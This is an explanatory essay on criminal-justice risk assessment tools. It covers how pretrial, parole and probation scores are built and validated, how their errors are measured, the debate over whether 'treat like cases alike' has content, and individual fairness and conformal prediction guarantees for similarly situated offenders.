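# Algorithmic risk assessment in criminal justice and the equal treatment of similarly situated offenders

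## How risk scores are made and what treating like cases alike requires

A risk assessment tool is a formula or trained model that uses recorded facts about a person, such as age and number of prior convictions, to forecast an outcome, usually a new arrest but sometimes a new conviction or a missed court date. Judges, probation officers and parole boards across the United States read these forecasts alongside the rest of a case file. The tools appeal partly because a formula gives the same answer whoever applies it. Whether this consistency amounts to equal treatment depends on who counts as similarly situated, meaning alike in every respect that should matter to the decision, and people disagree about which respects those are.

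### Where forecasts enter a case

Judges first use risk scores soon after arrest, when they decide whether to release a defendant, and on what conditions, or hold them in jail until trial. The defendant has not yet been convicted of the new charge. Stevenson and Cox (2026) report in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that people in pretrial detention make up roughly a fifth of everyone behind bars in the country.

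At sentencing, a low forecast can tip a judge toward probation and a high one toward prison. Probation departments use scores to decide how closely to supervise someone and which programs the person must attend. Prisons use them to plan programs and choose between low-security and high-security housing. Where a state has parole, the board's decision can move a release date by years, and another score may then set the level of supervision after release. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, call the consequences life-altering. That description fits bail, sentencing and parole, but a wrong forecast on probation may lead to no more than some extra appointments.

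Who picks the tool also varies. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, a federally funded information service, surveyed 43 states for its *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment* (2017). Parole supervision tools were nearly always uniform across a state, but in 54 percent of states local jurisdictions chose the pretrial tool. Two defendants with the same record could therefore be scored with different formulas in neighboring counties.

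### Building a score

To build a risk score for people awaiting trial, a county's analysts must first choose the outcome to predict. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free pretrial tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation commissioned, has separate scales for three outcomes: a missed hearing that leads the court to issue a warrant, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Under the scoring guide in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), an arrest counts even if the police only issue a citation. The analysts must also choose a follow-up period. The PSA covers the time until the case ends, while a parole tool may cover several years, and a longer period gives everyone more time to be arrested. A "30 percent risk" therefore means little without a stated outcome and follow-up period.

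Developers next gather past cases and choose predictors, the recorded facts that the tool will use. The PSA's developers collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019), and used about 750,000 of them. They left out incomplete records and defendants who had stayed in jail, since those defendants had no opportunity to miss a hearing or be arrested again while free. The developers tried hundreds of candidate predictors, including drug use, employment and housing. They kept nine, all from the current case and the criminal record, because interview answers did not improve the forecasts.

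The analysts then fit a formula to the past cases. The usual choice is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a predictor (for example, 1 if the person has a pending charge and 0 if not), and the computer picks the weights b that best fit the recorded outcomes. Raising the number e to the power b gives an odds ratio. If a pending charge has an odds ratio of 3, it raises a person's odds of arrest from 1 to 4 (a 20 percent chance) to 3 to 4 (about 43 percent). The PSA's developers rounded the odds ratios into whole points, which a clerk can add up by hand. Adding them is a shortcut, since odds ratios should be multiplied and only the b's added, but the developers accepted it to make scoring easier and the tool more portable.

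A hypothetical 22-year-old man is arrested for theft while an earlier charge is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date in the past two years. On the new-arrest scale he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. His total of 7 points out of a possible 13 converts to a score of 5 on a six-step scale. In the development data, 48 percent of defendants with a 5 had a new arrest. If he had turned 23 before the theft, he would have 2 fewer points and a score of 4, and 30 percent of defendants with that score had a new arrest. His actual chance of a new arrest presumably does not fall by 18 percentage points on his 23rd birthday.

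Before anyone relies on the formula, the analysts should test it on held-out cases, which were not used to fit it, because a formula can match chance patterns in the data that produced it. In *Parole Prediction*, the sociologist Karl Schuessler (1955) described an early demonstration by Barkev Sanders. Sanders scored 5,683 federal prisoners released over twelve months and found that violation rates rose steadily from the best scores to the worst. When Sanders applied the same scoring to 2,838 prisoners released in the following six months, the pattern became erratic. In the 2017 survey, 58 percent of the tools that states had purchased had no validation on the state's own population.

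The last step is to divide the scale into bands, often low, medium and high, and attach consequences to them. Each locality that uses the PSA sets its own consequences in a chart that matches scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this chart a Release Conditions Matrix.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical example illustrates the measures of error. A county uses a risk assessment tool to score 1,000 people, then releases them all. Police rearrest 400 of them within a year.

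| Band | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 25 | 225 | 10% |
| Medium | 250 | 75 | 175 | 30% |
| High | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 40% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 40 percent. A tool is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 30 percent of people given a 30 percent risk have the outcome. If this tool had assigned risks of 10, 30 and 60 percent to its three bands, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a judge would still not know which 300 of the 500 high scorers the police would arrest. Calibration is a basic thing to want from a forecast, yet very few validation studies report a measure of it, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note in their review of the field.

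For the other measures, officials have to turn the bands into a yes-or-no forecast. Say they treat "high" as a forecast of rearrest and everything else as a forecast of none. The result is a confusion table, which counts forecasts against actual outcomes:

| | Forecast: rearrest | Forecast: no rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Not rearrested | 200 | 400 | 600 |
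| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The 200 people whom the tool wrongly forecast to have the outcome are false positives, or false alarms. The 100 whom it wrongly forecast not to have the outcome are false negatives, or missed offenders. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool forecast to have it (200 of 600, or 33 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool forecast not to have it (100 of 400, or 25 percent). The positive predictive value is the share of people forecast to have the outcome who did have it (300 of 500, or 60 percent).

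The false positive rate and the positive predictive value both involve the same 200 false alarms and are often confused, but they have different denominators. Someone who would have stayed out of trouble cares about the false positive rate, because it gives the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk. A judge looking at a high score knows the forecast but not the outcome, and so needs the positive predictive value. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, make the same distinction and give a hypothetical example in which one measure changes while the other stays the same. Half of a group of women on parole fail, and a tool with false positive and false negative rates of 40 percent has a positive predictive value of 60 percent. For a group of men, they double the number of failures and keep both error rates at 40 percent. The positive predictive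 value rises to 75 percent solely because the base rate is higher.

The cost ratio is how many false alarms officials will accept to avoid one missed offender. Analysts calculate it from the table by dividing false positives by false negatives, here 200 by 100, or two to one. Moving the cut-off changes the ratio drastically, even though the scoring formula stays the same. If officials also treat "medium" as a forecast of rearrest, missed offenders fall from 100 to 25 and false alarms climb from 200 to 375, a ratio of fifteen to one, and the false positive rate rises above 62 percent. No statistic can settle which cut-off is right, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as a normative one.

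Overall accuracy, the share of forecasts that come true, can make a tool seem more useful than it is. The invented tool is right 70 percent of the time with the first cut-off, but a blanket forecast that nobody will be rearrested would be right 60 percent of the time. When the outcome is rare, a blanket forecast can be very accurate. Researchers therefore often prefer the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The invented tool gets 0.73. Real tools perform about as well. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Scores with AUCs in this range are informative, but many individual forecasts based on them are still wrong.

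### From Burgess to machine learning

The method is almost a century old. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He sorted them by 21 factors and gave each man one point for every category he fell into that had a below-average violation rate. In the table that Schuessler reprints, covering 1,000 men, 1.5 percent of those with 16 to 21 points violated parole, compared with 76 percent of those with 2 to 4 points. Those two groups were small, with 68 and 25 men. The largest group, 287 men with 7 to 9 points, had a violation rate of 44 percent, which gave little basis for predicting whether any one of them would violate parole.

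Burgess's factors included race or nationality, "mental age" and a "social type" such as hobo or ne'er-do-well. Stevenson and Cox trace them to eugenic criminology, the belief that crime comes mostly from people with inborn defects, and note that Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society. They worry that "high risk" may still label a kind of person, when much of the risk may lie in that person's circumstances. They do not think this history automatically discredits modern tools.

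Illinois began using a version of the tool in the 1930s and was the only state with one until the 1960s. By then, researchers had found most of the problems that occupy their successors. A 1949 study of 22 published tables found that they cut forecasting errors by an average of only 16 percent, compared with making the same forecast for everybody. Tables also became less accurate over time. When Michael Hakeem checked Illinois's 1938 table against men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates had fallen in all groups and the table overstated the risk. An early finding from Minnesota supported the use of simple scores, as George Vold found that counting the factors equally ranked parolees in nearly the same order as weighting them.

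Wider adoption began in the 1970s, when federal parole authorities built a score into their guidelines. Later tools added facts about a person's life to the criminal record. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product, draws on categories that include substance use, family, employment and living situation (R Street Institute, 2023). Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the details secret. COMPAS became the most disputed tool in 2016, after journalists at ProPublica compared its errors for Black and White defendants. By contrast, the PSA, completed in 2013, uses nine predictors, no interview and a public formula.

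The PSA is openly a weighted sum, and attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it is close to one, so neither is artificial intelligence in the sense most people now give the term. Machine learning methods search for more complicated patterns. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one such tool in use, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees. Their review finds mixed evidence on whether machine learning forecasts crime better than older methods. One likely reason is that the predictors are few and simple (age, record, pending charges), so there may be few complicated patterns to find.

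The simple tools are widely used. According to Stevenson and Cox (2026), risk assessment informs bail and pretrial detention in more than 1,000 counties and sentencing in at least 27 states. The county figure should be treated as approximate because it comes from *National Landscape*, an undated database from two campaign groups, the Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice. The count for the PSA alone is firmer. *Implementing the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, lists four entire states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere as users, with some adoptions as recent as 2026.

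### Which likenesses count

People judge these tools by the principle that like cases should be treated alike, which is how lawyers condense an idea from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle described just distribution as equal shares for equals and unequal shares for unequals. He observed that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that democrats, oligarchs and aristocrats each mean something different by merit.

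In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that the formula "treat like cases alike" has no content. If "alike" means identical in every respect, the formula never applies to anyone, and if one shared trait is enough, everyone must get the same treatment. "Alike" can only mean alike in the respects that some other rule picks out as relevant, and that rule already determines how each person should be treated. Suppose a county's rule is that every defendant with a score of 1 goes home, and a judge jails one of two defendants who score 1. The jailed defendant can complain that the judge broke the rule, and the complaint is complete without any mention of the other defendant. Westen concluded that lawyers should give up the language of equality because it adds only confusion. William Cohen explained in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?* that the same objection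 applies to the phrase "similarly situated", because a court cannot determine from the idea of equality alone whether two people are similarly situated.

Erwin Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is not enough by itself. He argued that we still need it because we have no other concept for recognizing that treating people differently matters at all. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, still held that equality is empty because of what the word means.

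The reply is partly right, as bail shows. Judges often have wide discretion, and a judge who jails one defendant and releases another with the same charge and record may have broken no rule. The jailed defendant's best complaint is then that the other was released, which puts the judge under pressure to give a reason. But the comparison can't establish which reasons are good, and on that point Westen's argument stands. Two people can both appeal to Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike and still disagree about whether to score the 22-year-old with the pending theft charge differently from a 23-year-old man with an identical record. Someone who thinks youth makes offenders more dangerous will find the difference proper, while someone who thinks youth makes them less to blame will find it perverse.

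The debate over risk assessment includes five accounts of what makes offenders alike. In the simplest, two offenders are alike when the recorded facts about them are the same, and the same facts must produce the same forecast. A more demanding account requires forecasts to be equally reliable for every profile, meaning every combination of predictor values, such as male, aged 26, with five prior arrests. Many critics of COMPAS compare racial groups instead. They want people who do not reoffend to have the same chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk whatever their race, and people who do reoffend to have the same chance of being missed. Another proposal is to score members of a disadvantaged group as if they belonged to an advantaged one, so that a Black offender receives the forecast he would have received as a White offender. For those who think punishment should follow desert, offenders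 are alike when they have committed the same crime with the same degree of blame, whatever they may do next.

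## The case for consistency: the same facts should give the same forecast

People who want the same recorded facts to give the same forecast usually start by describing decisions made without a formula. *Paroling Policy Guidelines* (1973), from the Parole Decision-Making Project, a research group that worked with the United States Board of Parole in the early 1970s, gives an example. A board makes one bank robber wait three years for another hearing because he might break the conditions of parole and because releasing him now would make light of his crime. It makes a similar robber wait five years for the same two reasons. Neither man can find out why the waits differ, because the board doesn't say how much weight it gave each reason.

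The board's chairman, Maurice Sigler, accepted the criticism. He admitted in the preface that members mostly did not know which factors they relied on, let alone whether a good military record outweighed a drinking problem. Without an explicit policy, he wrote, decision-makers tend to act as "rugged individualists". The project's experiments, which Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues reported in *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* (1974), supported him. When decision-makers could choose which items in a case file to read, different people used different information to reach the same decision.

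Later studies of judges found much the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on asylum and immigration cases in which judges varied extremely even though courts assigned the cases at random. Individual judges are also inconsistent over time. Some seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming more likely to decide a case one way after a run of decisions the other way, whatever its merits. In a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a simple two-factor rule best described how about three-quarters of the participants decided. This casts doubt on the argument for discretion that a judge can weigh everything about a person. If that result is typical, officials already follow rules, but unwritten ones that differ between officials.

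Leslie Wilkins, a co-director of the parole project, gave this view a philosophical basis by distinguishing fairness from justice. He used "justice" for comparing each case with an outside standard, such as the law, and "fairness" for comparing cases with one another. Fairness requires boards to treat similar persons in similar ways in similar situations. A board that was too harsh on everyone to the same degree would be fair but unjust. Wilkins thought that research could establish whether a board was fair, but that justice was a matter of belief. Sigler added a practical reason to begin with consistency: critics can't argue that a board gives some factor too much weight until they know what the weight is. This is a decent answer to Westen, since a published rule supplies the content he found missing and lets people challenge it.

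### The federal parole table

The board tried this at five prisons in the Northeast in October 1972 and extended it to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973. (Congress replaced the board with the US Parole Commission in 1976.) Hearing officers rated the severity of the crime and calculated a Salient Factor Score, which ran from 0 to 11, with higher scores for better prospects. Hoffman and Beck introduced the score in *Parole Decision-Making* (1974). They started with more than sixty facts about prisoners released in 1970 and kept nine that were related to success after release.

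Hoffman (1975), in *Federal Parole Guidelines*, lists the nine items and describes a prisoner who had forged $10,000 and scored 6. Hoffman does not say which items made up that score, so the right-hand column gives one hypothetical way to reach it.

| Item | Points available | Forger |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | None 2, one or two 1, more 0 | 1 |
| Prior incarcerations | None 2, one or two 1, more 0 | 1 |
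| Aged 18 or over when first committed to custody | 1 | 1 |
| Current offense did not involve car theft | 1 | 1 |
| No parole revocation or new offense on parole | 1 | 1 |
| No history of heroin or opiate dependence | 1 | 1 |
| Finished high school or equivalent | 1 | 0 |
| Six months of work or full-time school in the last two years | 1 | 0 |
| Plans to live with spouse or children | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 6 |

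The officers then looked up the customary time in prison, in months, for an adult who had behaved well there:

| Severity of offense | Very good (9–11) | Good (6–8) | Fair (4–5) | Poor (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low moderate | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
| Moderate | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |

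Forgery of $10,000 counted as a moderate-severity offense, so the range was 16 to 20 months. The man had served 12 months, and the board set another hearing in six months, when he would have served 18. If he had finished school, held a job and had a wife to go home to, he would have scored 9 and faced 12 to 16 months for the same crime. If he had instead had a history of heroin dependence, he would have scored 5 and faced 20 to 24 months.

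The researchers based these ranges on the board's past decisions. They calculated the median time that prisoners in each cell had served, smoothed the figures by eye, and added a margin on either side. They had offered to let the board rank the offenses and choose the terms itself, but the board wanted to get used to the table first. The table therefore gave each prisoner roughly the term the board had typically given similar prisoners, and repeated any mistakes the board had typically made.

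Officers could go outside the range if they wrote down why. In the first four months they stayed within it in 63 percent of initial hearings. In the first half of 1975 the share was 84 percent of 5,993 hearings, although Hoffman counted as within the range cases in which the court's sentence left the board no choice. Neither figure measures whether similar prisoners served more similar terms than before.

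By 2002 the score consisted of six criminal history items and no longer included school, work or family (U.S. Parole Commission, 2002). A version remained in the federal parole rules in February 2026, according to the text republished by CustomsMobile. The old and new scores are equally consistent, but they differ on whether a prisoner with a diploma and a prisoner without one are similarly situated. We cannot choose between the scores on consistency alone.

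### Formulas against unaided judgment

A consistent rule would be a poor replacement for officials who forecast better. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared a formula with expert judgment. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behavior. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts did in 6 to 16 percent.

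Parole officials were slow to take an interest in statistical forecasts. When the parole project asked federal board representatives to rate 101 items for their importance to parole decisions, a statistical forecast ranked 68th.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid challenged Meehl's finding when they found that laypeople recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right. In the three other datasets Lin and colleagues tried, the algorithms beat people every time, and the gap was especially wide when participants got no immediate feedback. Judges don't get immediate feedback either, since they may learn months later, or never, what became of someone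 they released. Participants in such experiments also read a short, tidy summary of relevant facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this probably makes human judgment look better than it is, because real case files are much messier.

### New York bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known comparison of an algorithm with real judges. They chose bail in New York City because the judge's task there is unusually narrow. Judges decide based on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). At sentencing, a judge may jail a low-risk offender simply because they think the crime deserves it. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on past cases by building many decision trees in sequence, each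 correcting the errors of those before it.

The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed them for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, so they might not have behaved like released defendants with the same record. The researchers partly solved this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. For example, one group of judges might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter group 80. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so the two groups see similar defendants. The researchers take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are on record, and remove the ten whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judges' 80 without guessing how any jailed defendant would have behaved.

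This method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. The researchers had to assume outcomes for these defendants, and they repeated the simulation under different assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

Judges were poor at separating high risks from very high ones. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as defendants with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. In the simulations, the algorithm could cut the "crime" rate by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in "crime". That term is misleading, because the main outcome was a missed court date.

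The researchers also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. This model did better than the judges themselves. It had learned their general policy, including its faults, and its advantage seems to have come mainly from applying that policy the same way in every case.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) later reanalyzed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges care about and estimated that at least 20 percent of them make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm only in the decisions where those mistakes occur gave better results. Whether to replace them in all decisions depended on the weight given to missed court dates and unnecessary detention. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA's recommendations produced more false alarms about new arrests than judges working alone. Dyevre and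 Shahvaroughi, who review both studies, call the observational evidence mixed. The case for formulas over unaided judgment is still good on average, but a county that adopts a nine-item checklist should not expect the gains that a much more complex algorithm achieved in a simulation.

### Measuring how alike two people are

A rule that gives the same answer for the same facts may still treat near neighbors very differently. The 22-year-old with a pending theft charge had a 48 percent risk on the PSA, and he would have had a 30 percent risk at 23. Their facts are not quite identical, so the bare demand for consistency has nothing to say about the gap. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a stronger condition, now known as individual fairness, which covers people who are merely similar:

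D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them, from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to the task to 1 for people who are not alike at all. M(x) is the set of probabilities that the rule gives to each possible outcome for x, and D is the difference between two such sets. One version of D, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each outcome. For the two young men, the chance of arrest differs by 0.18 and so does the chance of no arrest, which makes D = ½(0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18. The forecasts are therefore fair only if the distance d between the men is at least 0.18.

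Everything depends on how one measures that distance. Three hypothetical measures give different verdicts on the same forecasts:

| What the distance counts | Distance between the men | Is a gap of 0.18 allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Years of age, divided by 50 | 0.02 | No |
| Difference in past arrest rates at their scores | 0.18 | Yes |
| Charge and criminal record only | 0 | No, the forecasts must be identical |

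The condition also limits only the size of a difference, not its direction. Under the arrest-rate measure, a perverse rule that gave the older man 48 percent and the younger one 30 percent would pass too. Dwork and colleagues leave the direction to a second step, in which the system's operator picks the rule that best serves the operator's goals from all those that satisfy the condition. They wanted a regulator or a civil rights organization to choose the distance, which would be public and open to revision. They acknowledged that finding and justifying a distance is among the hardest parts of their scheme.

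A single risk threshold, which many people would regard as the most natural form of consistency, violates this condition. If a county jails everyone at 30 percent or above, a defendant at 30 percent is certain to go to jail and one at 29 percent is certain to go home. Their probabilities of jail differ by 1, the largest possible difference, although the two defendants are almost the same. Dwork and colleagues avoid such jumps by letting the rule choose at random, so that the probability of jail could rise gradually with risk. Two defendants with identical facts would then have equal chances, but one might go to jail and the other go home. Few supporters of consistency in criminal justice would accept such a lottery.

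Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects that similar treatment does not guarantee fair treatment, because a rule can treat similar people similarly while making them worse off for no good reason. A county could do this by jailing everybody, or by adding ten percentage points to every forecast, which would leave two people 18 points apart still 18 points apart. Fleisher also objects that if developers learn a measure of similarity from people's opinions about who is similar, it may encode those people's biases. Fleisher adds that measuring similarity requires moral judgments about which features are relevant, so individual fairness can't define fairness without going in a circle.

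The last objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose one prisoner committed the more serious crime, another has done much less to reform, and a parole board can't say which to release first. If the two were tied, one more completed course should decide the matter in favor of whoever took it. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the seriousness of a crime and progress toward reform don't trade off at a fixed rate. A distance measure needs such a rate because it turns every difference between two people into one number.

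Fleisher seems right to conclude that individual fairness is one tool among several for reducing bias. The circularity objection, which repeats Westen's argument, defeats the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. It is a weaker objection to using individual fairness as a check on officials who have already published a distance between cases. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any breach of such a standard should be provable from finite evidence. With a published distance, two case files can be enough. A prisoner who finds a near-identical case with a very different forecast has proof of a breach and doesn't need statistics on thousands of people.

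### Consistent but unreliable

A tool that gives the same forecast for the same facts may still forecast badly. The parole researchers built their score on 902 released prisoners and tested it on 1,581 others. They counted a release as a success if, within two years, the person had no new sentence of 60 days or more and had not gone back to prison for violating parole.

| Score | Success rate, cases used to build the score | Success rate, test cases |
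|---|---|---|
| Very good (9–11) | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| Good (6–8) | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| Fair (4–5) | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Poor (0–3) | 49.8% | 55.4% |

For the two better groups, the first column was within 2 points of what happened in the test. For the two worse groups, it was too pessimistic by 6 to 8 points. Chance may explain some of that gap, since the test had only 902 people across four groups. Even if the percentages had been exactly right, the score would have been much less informative about some prisoners than about others. A board that expected everyone with a "very good" score to succeed would have been wrong about 9 in 100. Among those with a "poor" score, who stayed in prison longest under the table, 55 in 100 succeeded and 45 failed, so predicting the same outcome for all of them would have been wrong about half the time.

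Differences between individual profiles can be larger still. A county's files might cover 4,000 men of 24 with two prior arrests, of whom police rearrested 1,200, and ten women of 60 with a pending charge, of whom police rearrested three. Both rates are 30 percent. The true rate for the men is probably between 29 and 31 percent, but for the women it could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 60. A judge who sees "30 percent" on two score sheets cannot tell that one number is based on thousands of cases and the other on ten.

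Most tools apply the same weights to everyone instead of calculating a separate rate for each profile, and those weights come mostly from the common profiles. On the PSA, a pending charge counts as much for a 60-year-old as for a 22-year-old. If a pending charge is a weaker sign of risk in older women, the formula will overstate the risk for every older woman who has one. Erratic judges would at least have been lenient with some of them. Comparing two of these women's files would not reveal the error, because the formula would have made the same one in both.

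## A guarantee for offenders with the same predictor values

A judge could tell a well-supported "30 percent" from a shaky one if every forecast came with an accurate statement of its reliability. Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) proposed such a statement for a large city's probation department in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*. Their method can list several possible outcomes, such as "no arrest or a nonviolent arrest", instead of only the most likely one, and it attaches a probability that the list includes what actually happens. Statisticians call the list a prediction set and the probability its coverage. The method uses conformal prediction, which calculates from past cases how long the lists need to be and works with any forecasting model.

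The two statisticians had already tried the technique on 300,000 people at arraignment in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020). In the probation paper, published in *The Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2023, they argue that coverage should ideally hold separately for every profile, which they think would help ensure that officials treat similarly situated offenders similarly.

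### The probation data

The department has wide discretion over what probation involves. Someone who seems dangerous may face home detention, GPS monitoring, frequent drug tests and unannounced visits, while someone who seems safe may only have to update an address at an electronic kiosk once a month. Like Pennsylvania's parole board, the department used machine learning, and it had sorted people with a random forest since 2007. After a randomized trial, it gave light supervision to everyone with a forecast of no arrest.

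Kuchibhotla and Berk had records on 102,555 people who began probation between 2009 and 2013, with two years of follow-up for each. They distinguished three outcomes: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, and no arrest. The 17 predictors came from routine records:

- age and gender
- age at first arrest and at first arrest for violence
- years since the latest arrests for violence and for weapons
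- numbers of past jail and prison terms
- numbers of prior arrests for murder, violence, property crime, drug distribution and weapons
- numbers of current charges for violence, drugs, property crime and firearms

They split the records at random and used half to train a classifier, a model that gives each person a probability for each of the three outcomes. Like the New York bail algorithm, it consisted of many decision trees built in sequence. They weighted the errors in training. Missing someone who would have a violent arrest counted about five times as much as expecting violence from someone whom the police would not arrest at all. The other 51,277 people served as the test:

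| Actual outcome | Forecast: no arrest | Forecast: nonviolent arrest | Forecast: violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 18,661 | 8,120 | 3,753 | 30,534 |
| Nonviolent arrest | 3,617 | 10,274 | 2,410 | 16,301 |
| Violent arrest | 682 | 1,009 | 2,751 | 4,442 |
| Total | 22,960 | 19,403 | 8,914 | 51,277 |
| Share of forecasts that were wrong | 19% | 47% | 69% | |

Forecasts of violence were the least reliable and could have the harshest consequences. Of the 8,914 people who received one, 2,751 had a violent arrest and 3,753 had no arrest of any kind. These errors result largely from the five-to-one weighting. Kuchibhotla and Berk still consider the results an improvement, because forecasting violence for everybody would have been wrong 91 percent of the time, and forecasting no arrest for everybody would have been wrong 41 percent of the time.

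The 19 percent error rate for forecasts of no arrest, in the bottom row of the table, is an average over 22,960 very different people, so an officer can't assume that it applies to each of them. The classifier might give one person a probability of no arrest far above the alternatives, and give another 0.45 for no arrest, 0.42 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.13 for a violent one. It would forecast no arrest for both, even though the second person's top two probabilities are nearly equal.

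### Coverage on average and coverage for every profile

Conformal prediction normally comes with a marginal guarantee, which Kuchibhotla and Berk call unconditional:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

X is a future offender's profile, Y is that person's later outcome, and C(X) is the prediction set for the profile. The symbol ∈ means "is in", and α is the share of misses that officials will tolerate, such as 0.10 for 90 percent coverage. The guarantee holds on average across all offenders. If the department makes prediction sets for 100 future probationers with varied profiles, about 90 of the sets should contain the true outcome.

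The conditional guarantee is much stronger:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

The vertical bar means "given that", and x is one particular profile. Kuchibhotla and Berk give the example x = (26, male, 5), a 26-year-old man with five prior arrests. Of 100 future men with this profile, about 90 should have an outcome in the set C(26, male, 5). The same must be true of 60-year-old women with no prior arrests, and of every other profile.

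A hypothetical caseload of 1,000 people shows how much the first guarantee can conceal:

| Profiles | People | Outcome in the set | Outcome not in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Unusual | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Coverage is exactly 90 percent overall, so the department has kept the marginal guarantee. But people with unusual profiles make up a fifth of the caseload and have 60 percent of the misses. Their prediction sets are wrong 30 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for everyone else. Every sheet is labeled "90 percent," so an officer can't tell from the label which sets are less reliable.

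Similar but usually smaller gaps occur in real data. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) predicted how much medical care people would use, giving ranges meant to contain the true figure 90 percent of the time. When they calibrated a standard method on everyone together, coverage was 92 percent for nonwhite people and 87 percent for white people. Calibrating each group separately brought both to 90 percent. The researchers regard equal coverage as a form of equal treatment because the decision-maker can then rely on the stated probability equally for both groups.

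Kuchibhotla and Berk's remark about similarly situated offenders needs some care, because any fixed rule already gives identical profiles identical forecasts. C(26, male, 5) is a single set, and every man of 26 with five prior arrests receives it, even if it is wrong for most of them. What the conditional guarantee adds is a relation between people with different profiles. The man's set and the 60-year-old woman's set would both be right at least 90 percent of the time, so an officer could trust the label on either sheet. (The formula sets only a minimum, so one profile could still have higher coverage than another.)

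A conditional guarantee is a good answer to the problem of the older women with a pending charge, whose risk a formula might overstate in every case. A model that forecast badly for these women would have to list more outcomes for them until coverage reached 90 percent. The officer would see from the longer lists that the forecast was vague.

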